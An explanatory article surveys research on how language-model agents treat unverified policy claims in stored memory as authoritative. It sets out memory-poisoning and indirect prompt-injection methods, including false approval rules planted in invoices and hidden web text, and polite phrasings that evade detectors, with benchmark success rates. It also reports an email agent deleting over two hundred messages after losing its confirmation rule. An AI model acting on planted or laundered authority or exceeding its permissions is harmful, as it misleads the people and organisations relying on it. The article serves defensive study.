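# How language models treat unverified policy claims in stored memory or context as authoritative

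## What a stored policy claim is and why a model cannot check it by reading

A large language model generates text by predicting what follows the text it receives. Companies use such models to build agents, which are programs that send e-mails, change records or pay bills by calling other software. Much of that work depends on rules specific to one organisation, which an agent often reads in notes that someone, or the agent itself, saved earlier. A policy claim is a statement in the model's input that an organisation's rule, permission or exception is in force. Agents frequently act on such claims, although the text rarely establishes who made them or whether that person had the authority to set the rule.

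Agents need stored rules to do their jobs. *Organizational Memory for Agentic Business Process Execution* (Kirchdorfer, Rebmann and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the software company SAP, describes an agent that compares supplier invoices with purchase orders. When the two differ, the right decision may depend on a procedure that accepts price deviations below EUR 250 from preferred suppliers, a procurement policy that sends every deviation on medical equipment to compliance review whatever the amount, and an internal article about who is responsible at which plant. A general-purpose model has none of this information. A company could write the rules into each agent's instructions, but across thousands of agents the copies would become inconsistent, so Kirchdorfer and colleagues argue for one shared memory that people govern.

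### How a harness assembles the context

The harness is the ordinary software around the model that runs the tools, manages the memory and selects what the model reads. The context is everything the model reads before it produces its next output. It usually includes a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the user's messages, the model's earlier replies, tool results and text from stored memory. The agent system keeps stored memory between tasks or sessions and later puts text from it back into the model's input.

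All of this reaches the model as one sequence. OpenAI describes how this works for its open gpt-oss models in a guide to their "harmony" format. The harness writes every message in the same pattern: an opening marker, a header with a role, a marker that ends the header, the content, and a closing marker. The five roles are system, developer, user, assistant and tool. In the guide's example, a user asks about the weather in San Francisco and the model outputs a call to a weather function. The harness runs the function and appends the result (sunny, 20 degrees) as a new message with the function's name in the header. It then opens an assistant message at the end and sends the whole string again, and the model continues from there. The model reads text in units called tokens, and the markers are tokens just as the words are.

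A role records the channel through which a text arrived, but not who wrote it. A policy page from the finance department, an email from a supplier and a stranger's comment on a public website can all arrive as tool output.

None of the five roles is reserved for recalled memory, so the harness designer has to put it under one of them. In Claude Code, a coding agent, Anthropic delivers the project's instruction file as a user message after the system prompt. According to OWASP's *Memory Is a Feature. It Is Also an Attack Surface* (2026), a post by a co-lead of the security organisation's work on memory attacks, version 2.1.50 of Claude Code removed user memories from the system prompt after Cisco researchers reported a vulnerability. A software update can therefore change a stored sentence's place in the instruction hierarchy, the ranking that determines whose instructions prevail in a conflict,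 without changing who wrote the sentence or whether it is true.

Role markers don't reliably separate one source from another either. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) say that one of the basic weaknesses of agents is that the model processes its input as a single flattened sequence, with no structural separation of instructions from data. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found that models tend to infer who is speaking from how a passage sounds, even when its marker indicates another role.

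### How memory is written and how it comes back

Dash and colleagues distinguish short-term memory, which ends with the session, from long-term memory, which later sessions draw on. They place policies in the factual part of long-term memory, next to user preferences and domain knowledge. They formally describe a memory system as a triple (S, W, R), where S is a store, W is a function that turns a context into an update of the store, and R is a function that takes a query and returns some of the stored entries. In the systems they describe, R returns those entries without checking where they came from.

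The simplest form of memory is a note file that the harness loads when a session starts. Claude Code has two kinds. People write CLAUDE.md files, which hold instructions for a project or a whole organisation. The model writes what Anthropic calls auto memory, which holds notes on the user's role, corrections, ongoing work and where to find outside information. The harness loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the auto-memory index, whichever comes first, and the model opens longer topic files when it needs them. If several instruction files apply, the harness joins them end to end, and none overrides another. Anthropic describes both kinds as "context, not enforced configuration" and warns that the model may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instructions.

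Other systems keep many short entries in a database. A model typically writes these in a step called consolidation, which turns a conversation into a few lasting statements. When a request comes in, the harness commonly runs a similarity search. It converts the request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, compares this with the lists for the stored entries, and puts the closest matches into the context. A request to pay an invoice therefore brings up entries about approving invoices. The search measures how close the subjects are, so an entry with the wrong approval limit matches as well as one with the right limit.

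Compaction produces the third form. When a long working history fills the context, the harness has a model write a summary that replaces the history. Claude Code then rereads the project's main instruction file from disk, but an instruction the user gave only in conversation can disappear. *Agent Memory Is a Surface for Endogenous Authorization Laundering* (Cerruti, Okamoto and Erol, 2026) describes a case from February 2026 in which, during compaction, an e-mail agent lost its owner's instruction to confirm before acting. The agent then deleted over two hundred messages it had only been asked to review. A summary can also keep a permission but drop the condition on it.

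### An invented example: the $8,200 invoice

In a hypothetical case, a company's accounts agent pays supplier invoices, and its memory contains the entry "Finance policy: invoices under $10,000 from existing suppliers need no second approval". The company's real limit is $5,000. The agent receives a request to pay an existing supplier $8,200. The entry would allow the agent to pay immediately, although the real policy requires a second person to approve the payment.

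Suppose first that the real policy is also in the context, perhaps in the developer's instructions or on a policy page that a tool has fetched. The model can then see that the two figures conflict, which at least gives it a reason to stop and ask. It may not be able to tell from the two sentences alone which figure applies, because the $10,000 entry could be an error or could record a recent decision to raise the limit. Kirchdorfer and colleagues, for example, discuss a firm that lowers its tolerance for invoice mismatches from EUR 250 to EUR 100. An old note and a new one would then contradict each other, though each was correct when it was written.

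If the real policy is not in the context, nothing there contradicts the entry, which is specific, on topic and phrased the way finance departments write. $8,200 is less than $10,000 and the supplier is an existing one, so the conclusion follows from the entry. The model cannot find the mistake by rereading its context, because the $5,000 figure isn't there. The agent would have to check a policy register or ask someone in finance. *Remember, Verify, or Ask?* (2026), a study of how agents should handle memories when they reuse them, supports this kind of outside check. Under its decision rules, an agent should verify second-hand or dated policy claims against an authoritative source where one is available.

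If a model handles a visible conflict well in an experiment, it has shown that it can compare two statements, but this is weak evidence about what it will do when it has only one statement.

### Truth, entitlement and coverage

Three separate questions affect whether the agent may rely on the entry: does the company have this rule today, did the claim's source have the authority to set it, and does it cover this payment to this supplier?

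A reader cannot tell from the sentence about the $10,000 limit whether it is true, because the wording would be the same if the company's limit were $5,000. If finance changes the limit, a true sentence can become false while its text stays the same. Some claims are implausible enough that they should arouse suspicion, such as an entry that exempts all payments from approval, but a $10,000 limit is as plausible as a $5,000 one.

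Entitlement is a source's authority to set a rule or permit an action, which is distinct from whether its statement is true. The two are harder to tell apart for policies than for ordinary facts, because a person with the right to set a rule can make a claim true by announcing it. If a finance director with that right announces that the limit is now $10,000, the limit becomes $10,000. A supplier who writes the same sentence in an e-mail is at most reporting a rule, and even a correct report gives the supplier no authority over how the company approves payments.

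The words "Finance policy:" at the head of the entry do not help, since anyone can type them. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, give a compact demonstration of why the text cannot settle the matter. In one history a user says that she lives in Seattle; in another, a third party reports it and the user never confirms it. Consolidation can turn both into the same stored line, "The user lives in Seattle", although only the first history entitles the agent to update the user's profile. Write H⁺ for the history that authorises the update, H⁻ for the one that does not, and C for consolidation. If C(H⁺) = C(H⁻) = m, then any test that reads only m must return the same verdict in both cases, while the correct verdicts differ. A cleverer reader does not escape this, because the information is no longer there. (Zhan and colleagues call the loss authority collapse.)

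Provenance, the record of where a piece of text came from and which steps it passed through, could answer the question. That record has to come from outside the text, because a phrase like "approved by the finance director" inside the entry is only more text from the same unknown writer. Claude Code records the kind of each auto-memory note and when it was last changed, which helps a reader judge its age, but neither field identifies who set a rule. The architecture of Kirchdorfer and colleagues links every stored rule to its source document, and they want each rule to have an owner, such as finance for payment policies. *SAFE-Mem* (2026), a design for secure agent memory, applies the same principle to saving. When a user asks the agent to remember something from a document, the document's text can determine which of its claims the request covers but never how much authority they gain, so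 a request to remember a preference cannot turn a line of the document into a permission.

Reading the entry only partly settles whether the rule covers a payment. The entry names an amount and a class of suppliers, so a model can tell that an invoice for $12,000 falls outside it. But the model cannot confirm from the entry alone that a payment is covered. Whether the supplier counts as "existing" depends on the company's supplier register, and an exception may be in another document, as the compliance rule for medical equipment is in the SAP example. The phrase "no second approval" also does not establish that anyone has given the first. Zhan and colleagues make the general point with a calendar tool, which can show that a time slot is free, but that does not justify concluding that the user wants to book it.

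A stored policy claim can be wrong even when its source is recorded correctly. In a test case from Cerruti and colleagues, an approver allows a buyer to purchase lunches and coffee from one vendor for up to $6,000 and later narrows the permission to lunches. The approver named in a memory that still lists coffee did give that permission, but it is out of date. Cerruti and colleagues note that checking where a permission came from does not reveal errors in its scope or period of validity.

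### Planted claims and accidental ones

Security researchers mostly encounter false policy claims as a product of attacks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary entry *prompt injection* defines the term as an attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a prompt from a more trusted party, such as the application's designer. The attack is indirect when the attacker has no access to the system and instead leaves text where the system will read it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides in a CV an instruction to approve it for interview. David C argues that developers can prevent SQL injection, an older attack on databases, because a database can keep a query and its data strictly apart, but that a language model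 has no such separation because it only ever predicts the next token.

Memory poisoning is an attack that puts false or harmful content into stored memory so that it affects later behaviour. Dash and colleagues distinguish it from prompt injection by how long it lasts. An injected instruction must be present in the context each time it is to work, whereas a poisoned memory needs only one successful write, and the system then supplies the text itself in future sessions.

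A defence built on separating instructions from data can miss policy claims. The entry about $10,000 is a statement about the company rather than a command, and an accounts agent is supposed to look up and use such statements. A model that refused every command in its data could therefore still accept the entry and pay the $8,200.

The entry could come from an attack or an honest mistake. A supplier could have planted it in the small print of an invoice, a colleague might have misremembered the limit in a chat, or the agent might have summarised a discussion about raising the limit as though finance had agreed. Cerruti and colleagues built their tests entirely from histories without an attacker, and the agents' own record-keeping still produced false authority, meaning stored records that show an action as permitted when the true history does not permit it.

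## How outsiders plant false policies in memory

An outsider can put a false policy into an agent's memory without access to that memory. If a supplier prints the false $10,000 limit at the bottom of an invoice, the accounts agent may save it as a fact about the company while processing the invoice. The entry then has no effect until the agent retrieves it while handling a payment request.

The attack works only if the agent saves the claim, recalls it and acts on it. An agent that saves 80% of planted claims, recalls half of those and acts on half of what it recalls will act on 20% of the planted claims. Researchers often report the rate for only one step, so a study may report a high rate of saved claims even when the agent rarely causes harm.

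The security company Forcepoint demonstrated this kind of attack from start to finish on a travel assistant in 2026. According to ITPro's *Trust your AI agents?*, the researchers put text on a web page that human visitors could not see. A helper program extracted all the text on the page and passed it to the model, and the assistant saved the hidden part as a useful fact. When a user later asked for travel advice, the assistant recommended the attacker's fake provider. Forcepoint says an attacker could also plant fake internal procedures, security rules and approval chains this way. The example comes from a vendor, and ITPro gives no success rate, so it shows that the attack is possible but not how common it would be.

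### How an outsider's text gets saved

Dash and colleagues made the most systematic study of how planted text enters memory. They assume an attacker who controls only outside content, such as web pages, documents and emails. The attacker cannot read or edit the memory, change the system prompt or write messages as the user, and does not know which model the agent runs on.

Text can reach an agent's long-term memory through four write channels. In an explicit write, something in the context tells the agent to remember a statement, and the agent stores it as given. In a system-prompt-driven write, the developer has given the model a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant, and the model chooses what to save. A compaction-driven write saves the summary that the model makes during compaction or at the end of a session. In an experience-to-procedure write, the agent turns a task it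 has just completed into a reusable skill, a list of steps to follow for similar tasks. Only the explicit write needs a command to remember something specific, so a false policy can enter through the other three channels because the model judges it worth keeping.

Dash and colleagues trace the attacks to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which does not reliably separate instructions from data or keep track of which source supplied a statement. Two are in the prompts, where developers describe what to save in vague terms and include no instruction to treat outside sources differently when summarising. The other five are in the architecture. Nothing checks the entries a model decides to save before they enter the store, text from all sources shares one context, outside text can influence when compaction happens, and nothing inspects a new skill before the agent saves it. Finally,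 agents that revise their own skills treat every run without an error as confirmation, so a planted step becomes more firmly embedded each time the agent uses it.

The attack closest to the invoice example is policy-conformant fact injection, in which outside text presents a false rule as ordinary procedure without any command to remember it. "Policy" here means the agent's own rule about what to save. The false statement conforms to that rule because it looks like useful knowledge about the world (a procedure, a standard, a company policy) or about the user. In one example from Dash and colleagues, a network administration document describes re-entering one's password on an outside website as standard procedure, and the agent saves this as network policy. The attack relies on the model losing track of the source, a saving rule too vague to exclude the statement, and the lack of any later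 check.

They built a benchmark, MPBench, to measure this attack and five others, with 3,240 attack cases and 2,997 harmless ones. They ran it on two open agent systems, OpenClaw and HERMES, both using GPT-OSS-120B and default settings. In each case, a user's request leads the agent to read outside content that contains the planted text. After the session, a second model judges whether the agent's memory holds the planted directive or a paraphrase of it. A new session then begins with a request on a related subject, and the second model judges whether the agent's response reflects the planted entry. The rate for this later effect counts only cases in which the agent had saved the entry.

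| Attack class | What the outside text contains | OpenClaw: saved | OpenClaw: later effect | HERMES: saved | HERMES: later effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit command insertion | A direct request to remember something | 18.3% | 44.2% | 42.7% | 86.3% |
| Conditional command insertion | A request to save something once the user gives a routine "yes" | 67.9% | 13.8% | 76.0% | 92.8% |
| Salience-driven compaction poisoning | One claim repeated, so that a summary keeps it | 45.1% | 11.3% | 85.2% | 69.9% |
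| Policy-conformant fact injection | A false rule or fact stated as normal procedure | 8.3% | 5.9% | 64.5% | 42.1% |
| False precedent insertion | An invented record of a past task that went well | 31.7% | 11.7% | 73.3% | 35.5% |
| Skill-procedure insertion | A task with a harmful step that the agent turns into a skill | not applicable | not applicable | 58.3% | 61.7% |

False rules rarely succeeded on OpenClaw. Multiplying the two rates gives about 0.5%, or roughly three of the 600 cases in this class, compared with about 27% on HERMES. Both agents ran the same model, so the difference must come from the software around it. Dash and colleagues point out that HERMES saves to memory far more freely. It also loads its memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memory only when the agent calls a search tool.

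These rates come from synthetic cases that another model wrote from templates. For e-mail, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark put the planted text in a labelled block beside the user's request, with an instruction to treat it as untrusted. A deployed agent would fetch such text through a tool, perhaps without a label.

*Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026) tested six models for what it calls sleeper memory poisoning, in which a document causes an assistant to save a fabricated memory about its user that takes effect in a later conversation. The researchers paired false memories with documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, creating 500 cases meant to change what the assistant said and 200 meant to change its actions. They tested assistants that saved memories themselves and assistants with a separate memory manager that monitored the conversation and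 selected what to keep. The table gives the results for memories aimed at actions. Its last two columns come from new sessions in which the user asked for something related to the false memory.

| Model | Saved by the assistant | Saved by a separate manager | Recalled | Acted on once recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 61.5% | 98% | 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 46.5% | 96% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 5.5% | 94% | 60% |
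| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 59.0% | 95% | 89% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 81.0% | 65.0% | 95% | 82% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 88.5% | 82.5% | 95% | 80% |

The saving rates reflect a strong attack. Pulipaka and colleagues used an automated search to find attack text that worked across many documents and instructed the assistant to store a memory. With a simpler attack from earlier work, GPT-5.5 saved only 2.5% of the same memories. A false rule that sits in a document with no instruction to save it might be saved no more often than that, so these rates are weak evidence about policy-conformant facts. The figures for recall and action are more relevant, because at those stages the original document is gone and only the saved memory matters.

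Claude Sonnet 4.6 stands out in the table for its resistance, but it was much less resistant to memories about conversation, saving 64.2% of them. The software setup also affected what models saved. GPT-5.5 saved nearly everything when the setup imitated OpenAI's and much less when it imitated Anthropic's or Google's. Sonnet still resisted memories aimed at actions in more permissive setups, which Pulipaka and colleagues take as a sign that its safety training contributes.

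They also tried 25 attacks by hand on each of three live web assistants, and 24 succeeded on ChatGPT, 24 on Claude and 22 on Kimi. They had picked attacks that had already worked in the main tests, which is why Claude's result here is so far above its rate in the table. The trial confirms that such attacks also work on real products, but it does not measure how often a new one would succeed.

Some memory systems barely filter what they save. In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested an attack they call GhostWriter on office assistants that read a user's e-mail and calendar. The attacker sends an ordinary-looking message containing a false claim, for example that a colleague's address has changed. The researchers wrote 16 such scenarios and ran them on five memory systems with four models each, after every assistant had built up memory from a simulated working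 week. The assistants saved about 98% of the planted claims. Only Mem0 and ExpeL, two systems that rewrite content before storing it, ever failed to preserve one.

### Dormancy and recall

A planted rule has no effect until it is recalled, which depends mostly on whether a request concerns the same subject. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, the memory manager recalled false memories meant to influence actions for 94–98% of related requests but only 13–18% of unrelated ones. This helps an attacker who plants an approval limit, for example, because the requests that trigger its recall are the ones it would affect.

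In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) tracked planted text over much longer periods. They built 155 sequences of office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, gave each task its own session, and added planted text to a single tool result, usually in the first session. An agent running GPT-5.6-Luna then worked through the remaining tasks with one of five memory systems. In sequences of up to 60 sessions, the effect faded with time for all the systems except Letta, which includes a core memory in the model's context in every session. With Letta, the agent was still carrying out the attacker's aim in about 15% of tasks more than 30 sessions later.

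A planted claim can also multiply in memory. When an agent recalls the claim and acts on it, the memory system also records that session, and the new record may repeat the claim. Yang and colleagues found such copies in all five systems. They suggest that several entries repeating the same content can make an instruction look like an established requirement or precedent. If so, a false approval rule could gain apparent support from records of payments the agent made because of it.

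Genuine entries make an attack harder, because the harness retrieves only a few entries for each request and may retrieve genuine ones instead of planted ones. Early studies tended to understate this effect because they started with a nearly empty memory. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack by an ordinary user on an agent whose memory all users share. The attacker only asks questions, but these contain a false explanation, for instance that one patient's data is now filed under another patient's number. The agent reasons from this explanation, then stores the question and its reasoning as an example for future use. When another user asks about the first patient, the harness retrieves the example, and the agent looks up the wrong person.

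The planted claim in this example is a small record-keeping rule, so MINJA closely resembles policy planting. However, the attacker must be a user of the system, which a supplier or website owner usually is not. Dong and colleagues tested a medical agent, a shopping agent and a question-answering agent, all running GPT-4 or GPT-4o. They got 98.2% of their malicious records into memory, and the agents produced the attacker's intended reasoning on 76.8% of later test questions. Their additional tests hinted that genuine queries can weaken the attack. On one set of hospital records, success fell from 68.9% to 31.1% as they raised the number of genuine queries from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% on a second hospital dataset and on the shopping tasks.

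In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (January 2026) repeated the attack on the medical agent under more realistic conditions. When the agent's memory started empty, the attack succeeded in 62% of tests with GPT-4o-mini and 53% with Llama 3.1 8B. When it started with six genuine records, two of them about the targeted patient, success fell to between 6% and 7% with GPT-4o-mini and to zero with Llama, although the Llama agent still accepted almost every planted record. Doubling the attack queries from two to four made little difference. When the harness retrieved ten records per question instead of three, success rose to 38% with GPT-4o-mini and 27% with Llama.

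Sunil and colleagues conclude that a hospital system with millions of records would be very hard to attack in this way, but their test used only one pair of patients, one question and two small models. It also ranked records by how many characters differed between two texts, whereas most memory systems compare meanings. More importantly, a planted entry competes mainly with genuine entries on the same subject. A company's memory may hold thousands of entries about invoices but only one, or none, about the approval limit. A false limit would then have little competition, however large the memory is.

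Yang and colleagues ran a larger test of the same idea. Before the tasks began, they filled the memory with an average of 48 sessions of genuine conversation. The effect of the planted text weakened in every memory system, but it disappeared only in Letta. With Memora, the most vulnerable system in this test, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in 5.3% of later tasks, but did so at least once in 45% of the task sequences. For an accounts agent that handles many payments, the 45% figure matters more, because one payment to the wrong party may be all the attacker wants. The added conversations were unrelated to the tasks, so the test does not show how often an agent would follow a false rule when the real rule is also in memory.

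### Acting on the recalled rule

Agents often act on a false memory once it is in the context, but not always. Pulipaka and colleagues report that the six models acted on a recalled memory in 60–89% of related agent tasks and 6–17% of unrelated ones. Memories worked best when they resembled useful background, such as a preference, a constraint or a workflow requirement, because the model could apply them and still appear to do what the user had asked. A false approval rule fits this description well because it resembles a constraint or workflow requirement.

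The 60–89% range applies only after the agent has saved and recalled the memory. The whole attack, from reading the document to acting in a related task, succeeded 3% to 66% of the time, depending on the model. Sonnet's results show why the stages should be measured separately. It saved very few of the memories aimed at actions, but when Pulipaka and colleagues gave every model the same false memories for the later sessions, Sonnet acted on 60% of them. Its caution about saving would therefore offer little protection if a false entry reached its memory another way, such as through a separate memory manager or a colleague's honest mistake.

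Yang and colleagues found lower rates. With their basic attack text, the agent carried out the attacker's aim in about a quarter of the sessions in which it recalled the text, and in 14% with Mem0. After they refined the text for each memory system, the rates ranged from 29% to 64%. The choice of tasks probably explains part of the gap with the sleeper study. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote requests to match each false memory, while the tasks in *MemoryDojo* come from an existing benchmark and often give the agent no opportunity to do what the attacker wants.

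In the GhostWriter tests, the planted claim changed the assistant's behaviour in about 60% of cases on average. ExpeL had the lowest rates, between 28% and 63% depending on the model. Torres and colleagues attribute this to ExpeL presenting memories to the model as examples of past attempts rather than as facts.

For GhostWriter, Torres and colleagues wrote each planted message in two versions, one that gave firm instructions and one that politely described a state of affairs. Some messages tried to widen what the assistant may do, for instance by letting it send e-mails the user had not reviewed. These messages had much less effect in the polite version, because the assistants tended to treat them as optional guidelines and kept to the limits their users had set. Except with Llama, polite wording did not cause a comparable drop for messages that changed a fact, such as a contact's address.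 Assistants may thus resist a false permission more than a false fact when the user's own rule contradicts the permission.

### Why a stated rule is harder to screen than a command

Many defences against prompt injection scan incoming text for signs of an attack, the clearest of which is a command where none belongs. Dash and colleagues tested four such detectors on their "strong-signal" attacks, which contain commands, repetition or other visible patterns, and their "weak-signal" attacks, which read like normal content and include the false rules. Every detector did worse on the weak-signal attacks. The best, PromptArmor, which asks a large language model to inspect the text, caught 84% of the strong-signal attacks and 43% of the weak-signal ones. PIGuard, a much smaller classifier, caught 52% and 18%.

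Retraining the detectors on examples of memory poisoning helped only partly. PIGuard's detection rate rose to 47% on weak-signal attacks but fell to 48% on strong-signal ones, so it still missed about half of each. PromptArmor did not improve. The other two detectors, DataFilter and CommandSans, also raised too many false alarms, flagging 53% and 45% of the harmless texts before retraining.

The gap was even larger for GhostWriter. When Torres and colleagues used PromptArmor with GPT-5.4-mini, it flagged 85% of the messages that gave firm instructions and 6% of those that described the same thing politely. Both versions of each message had the same goal, so the difference reflects the detector's sensitivity to tone. DataFilter did not catch any messages of either kind.

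A false rule is hard to detect because its wording does not show whether it is real or who set it. Genuine policy documents also state limits, name exceptions and describe procedures, so a detector that flagged every such statement would block the company's real policies too.

Checking memory when the agent saves an entry, rather than when it reads one, narrows the check to the entry the agent is about to store but does not supply the missing knowledge. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that covers several memory systems and model families, reports that existing checks at saving time become much less effective when attacks go beyond directly corrupting an entry. The harder cases include entries that are harmful only in combination with others and entries that stay inactive until a particular context arises. For example, an exception for "existing suppliers" could look harmless when the agent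 saves it but become dangerous when a second entry lists the attacker's company as an existing supplier.

Phrasing a false policy as ordinary procedure makes the attack harder to catch but also less likely to succeed on any single attempt. On HERMES, false rules and facts without a command affected later sessions in 42% of the cases where the agent had saved them, compared with 86% for direct commands. On OpenClaw, the agent seldom saved them. A low success rate may still be enough, since a web page or an invoice template can reach many agents with little effort from the attacker.

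## How saving a claim removes its source

An agent can lose track of who made a claim by saving it, even when nobody meant to deceive the agent. Suppose the accounts agent reads a supplier's guide that says invoices under $10,000 need no second approval. While the guide is in the context, the model can see that the sentence comes from a supplier. If the agent then saves "Invoices under $10,000 need no second approval", the rule will appear in later sessions with nothing to show that it came from a supplier.

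### What happens during consolidation

Consolidation starts when the harness gives a model part of a conversation, with each message labeled by role, and instructions about what to keep. The model selects content, rewrites each piece as a short statement that makes sense alone, and returns a list for the harness to store.

Zhan and colleagues represent the input as a sequence of pairs (xᵢ, rᵢ), where xᵢ is a piece of text and rᵢ is its role (system, user, assistant or tool). The output is a set of plain-text memories, m₁ to mₖ, so the role is lost unless the model writes it into a memory or the harness records it separately.

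The model's instructions may discourage it from mentioning the source. Zhan and colleagues adapted prompts from several memory products for their tests. The prompt based on Graphiti, which stores facts as a network, instructs the model to state the fact without commenting on confidence. The one based on Letta calls for narrow, factual wording. Such instructions are practical because entries must be short and usable without the original conversation. The prompt based on LangMem, another memory tool, instead instructs the model to mark reported or uncertain information as such.

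A source recorded in a separate field can still be lost. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) describes a fault in a system that merges similar lessons from past tasks. The merging step rebuilt each entry's data from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including a count of how much support each lesson had. The first version of that count also counted an item twice when the model repeated it within a merge, which made the lesson look better supported than it was.

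### When a lost source becomes authority collapse

Losing the source is a security problem when it widens what the agent may do with the claim. Zhan and colleagues express this as a condition on two sets of uses. Let p be the claim, H the history it came from and m the stored entry. The correct authority label for p in that history is ℓ*(p, H), and Π(ℓ*(p, H)) is the set of uses that this label permits. Π̂(m) is the set of uses that the stored entry implies. A false authority upgrade occurs when

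Π̂(m) ⊄ Π(ℓ*(p, H)),

that is, when the entry implies at least one use that the source did not permit. Authority collapse is the loss, during saving, of the distinctions between sources that would have prevented the upgrade. In the supplier example, the agent may use the sentence to answer a question about the supplier's guide but not to skip an approval. The saved entry reads like a company rule, so it appears to allow both.

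Zhan and colleagues give each memory one of three labels. An Authorized memory can support a fact about the user, a preference, a decision or an explicit instruction. An Attested memory records what a trusted source asserted but cannot by itself establish what the user wants. The agent may keep an Unendorsed memory as background, but needs the user's approval before using it for an action the policy protects. In the benchmark, statements by the user count as Authorized, those by the assistant as Attested and those in tool output as Unendorsed. The label depends on the message that established the whole claim, so the assistant cannot change it by repeating the claim.

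The labels concern entitlement, not how likely a claim is to be true. A user can authorise the agent to enter her postcode in her profile when she has misremembered it. Even an Authorized memory does not override separate privacy rules or a requirement to confirm an action.

Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Provenance-Role Collapse in Long-Term Agents via Typed Memory Representation*, study a related problem in answering factual questions. Agents confuse where information came from when memory is unstructured text, so Jin and colleagues store evidence separately from the claims it supports. This helps an agent judge whether a claim is well founded. But an agent that judges this correctly could still treat an accurate report about a user as the user's own decision, which is the error that concerns Zhan and colleagues.

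In authority laundering, an attacker deliberately exploits a false authority upgrade. The attacker places a claim where it has little authority and relies on consolidation to make it look like a user fact or standing rule. The claim can be true and need not contain a command. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a web page that recommends resuming a certain workflow when setting up monitoring. The agent saves this as "user workflow memory", and in a later task the workflow appears to be something the user has done before.

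Xu and colleagues found this kind of rewriting with all six of the small open models they used to write memories. On tasks adapted from an existing agent benchmark, 96–100% of the malicious cases produced a memory that presented outside content as the user's history, a workflow or something like a confirmation. The models were older and were prompted to write helpful memories without tracking trust, so these rates don't show how often current systems would do the same.

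*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) lists summarising as one of three laundering routes. In the other two, a trusted tool repeats untrusted content, or a claim appears to have independent support that it lacks (manufactured corroboration).

### How AuthMem-Bench isolates the effect of the source

To measure how often consolidation causes such upgrades, Zhan and colleagues built AuthMem-Bench, a set of paired conversations in which only the source of a claim differs. They took 50 customer-service histories (20 from airlines, 20 from shops and 10 from telecom companies) from two existing collections. They combined each history with seven kinds of improper transition from a source to a use, such as treating a third party's report as a fact about the user, to make 350 pairs.

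Each pair consists of two versions of a short exchange inserted into the history. In both, the user asks for something, the assistant calls a tool, the tool returns a result, and the assistant replies. In the authorising version, the user states the claim. In the other version, the same claim comes only from a source that cannot authorise its later use, and the user never adopts it. The two versions are identical apart from the inserted claim.

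Each claim contains a specific value, such as an invented city name, that appears nowhere else in the benchmark. A later request depends on this value but omits it, so the agent can act correctly only by taking it from memory. The same action is required in the authorising version and forbidden in the other. The test covers a single round of saving, whereas Cerruti and colleagues study errors that build up over repeated updates.

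### What the models saved

Zhan and colleagues tested seven consolidation prompts on each of seven models. Five of the prompts came from real memory products, and the other two were a general prompt of their own and a minimal control. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, the models upgraded 17.8% of the non-authorising claims, saved 8.2% with their source intact and omitted 74.0%. When the models saved such a claim, they therefore lost the limiting source about two times in three.

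The results varied widely between the seven kinds of transition. The table averages them over all 49 configurations.

| Original source | Improper use | Upgraded | Kept with source | Omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third party's report | Fact about the user | 39.1% | 15.6% | 45.4% |
| External procedure | Standing rule | 34.2% | 5.8% | 60.0% |
| Unendorsed claim | Operational fact | 16.6% | 4.8% | 78.7% |
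| Mixed user and tool evidence | Unqualified fact or rule | 16.0% | 3.3% | 80.7% |
| Assistant's suggestion | User's decision | 13.0% | 14.4% | 72.6% |
| External suggestion | User's preference | 3.3% | 12.5% | 84.2% |
| Tool's observation | User's intention or decision | 2.4% | 1.0% | 96.6% |

A system can look safer than it is if it omits claims, because an upgrade can occur only when the model saves the claim. The only configuration without an upgrade was GPT-5.5 with a prompt based on an older version of Mem0. It omitted all 350 non-authorising claims, so the test could not measure whether it would have preserved their sources. The prompt limited memories to information from user and assistant messages, which may explain why the model ignored so many claims in tool output.

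The models also omitted legitimate claims. Across the 49 configurations, they saved only 61.5% of the claims that users had stated themselves. A company might therefore find few false rules in its agents' memory, but many of the instructions the agents should follow might be missing too.

The prompt strongly affected whether a saved claim kept its source. With the researchers' general prompt, which instructed models not to add information about provenance, 96% of the non-authorising claims that models saved lost their source, compared with 47% with the LangMem prompt, which called for caveats. The overall upgrade rate was still about 16% of all non-authorising cases with each prompt, because models saved roughly twice as many of the claims with the LangMem prompt.

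### What happens when the model has to save the claim

To test whether the models were being cautious or just not saving the claim, Zhan and colleagues marked the claim in the conversation and extended the minimal prompt with an instruction to store it. With the minimal prompt alone, the models saved 25.3% of the non-authorising claims and upgraded 21.6%. With the mark and the instruction, they saved 83.5% and upgraded 55.8%. GPT-5.5's upgrade rate rose from 6.9% to 44.9%.

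Attackers can try to make the agent save planted claims, as Pulipaka and colleagues did. If the upgrade rate is low because the model ignores a claim, the rate may rise under such an attack.

In another version of the test, the prompt also included instructions to preserve each claim's source, its certainty and whether the user had endorsed it. The upgrade rate fell to 9.9%, although the models still saved 82.5% of the non-authorising claims and 98.6% of the authorising ones. In one example, Gemini 3.1 Pro first saved "The user's home city is Asterhaven", but with the extra instructions it attributed the statement to a third-party report.

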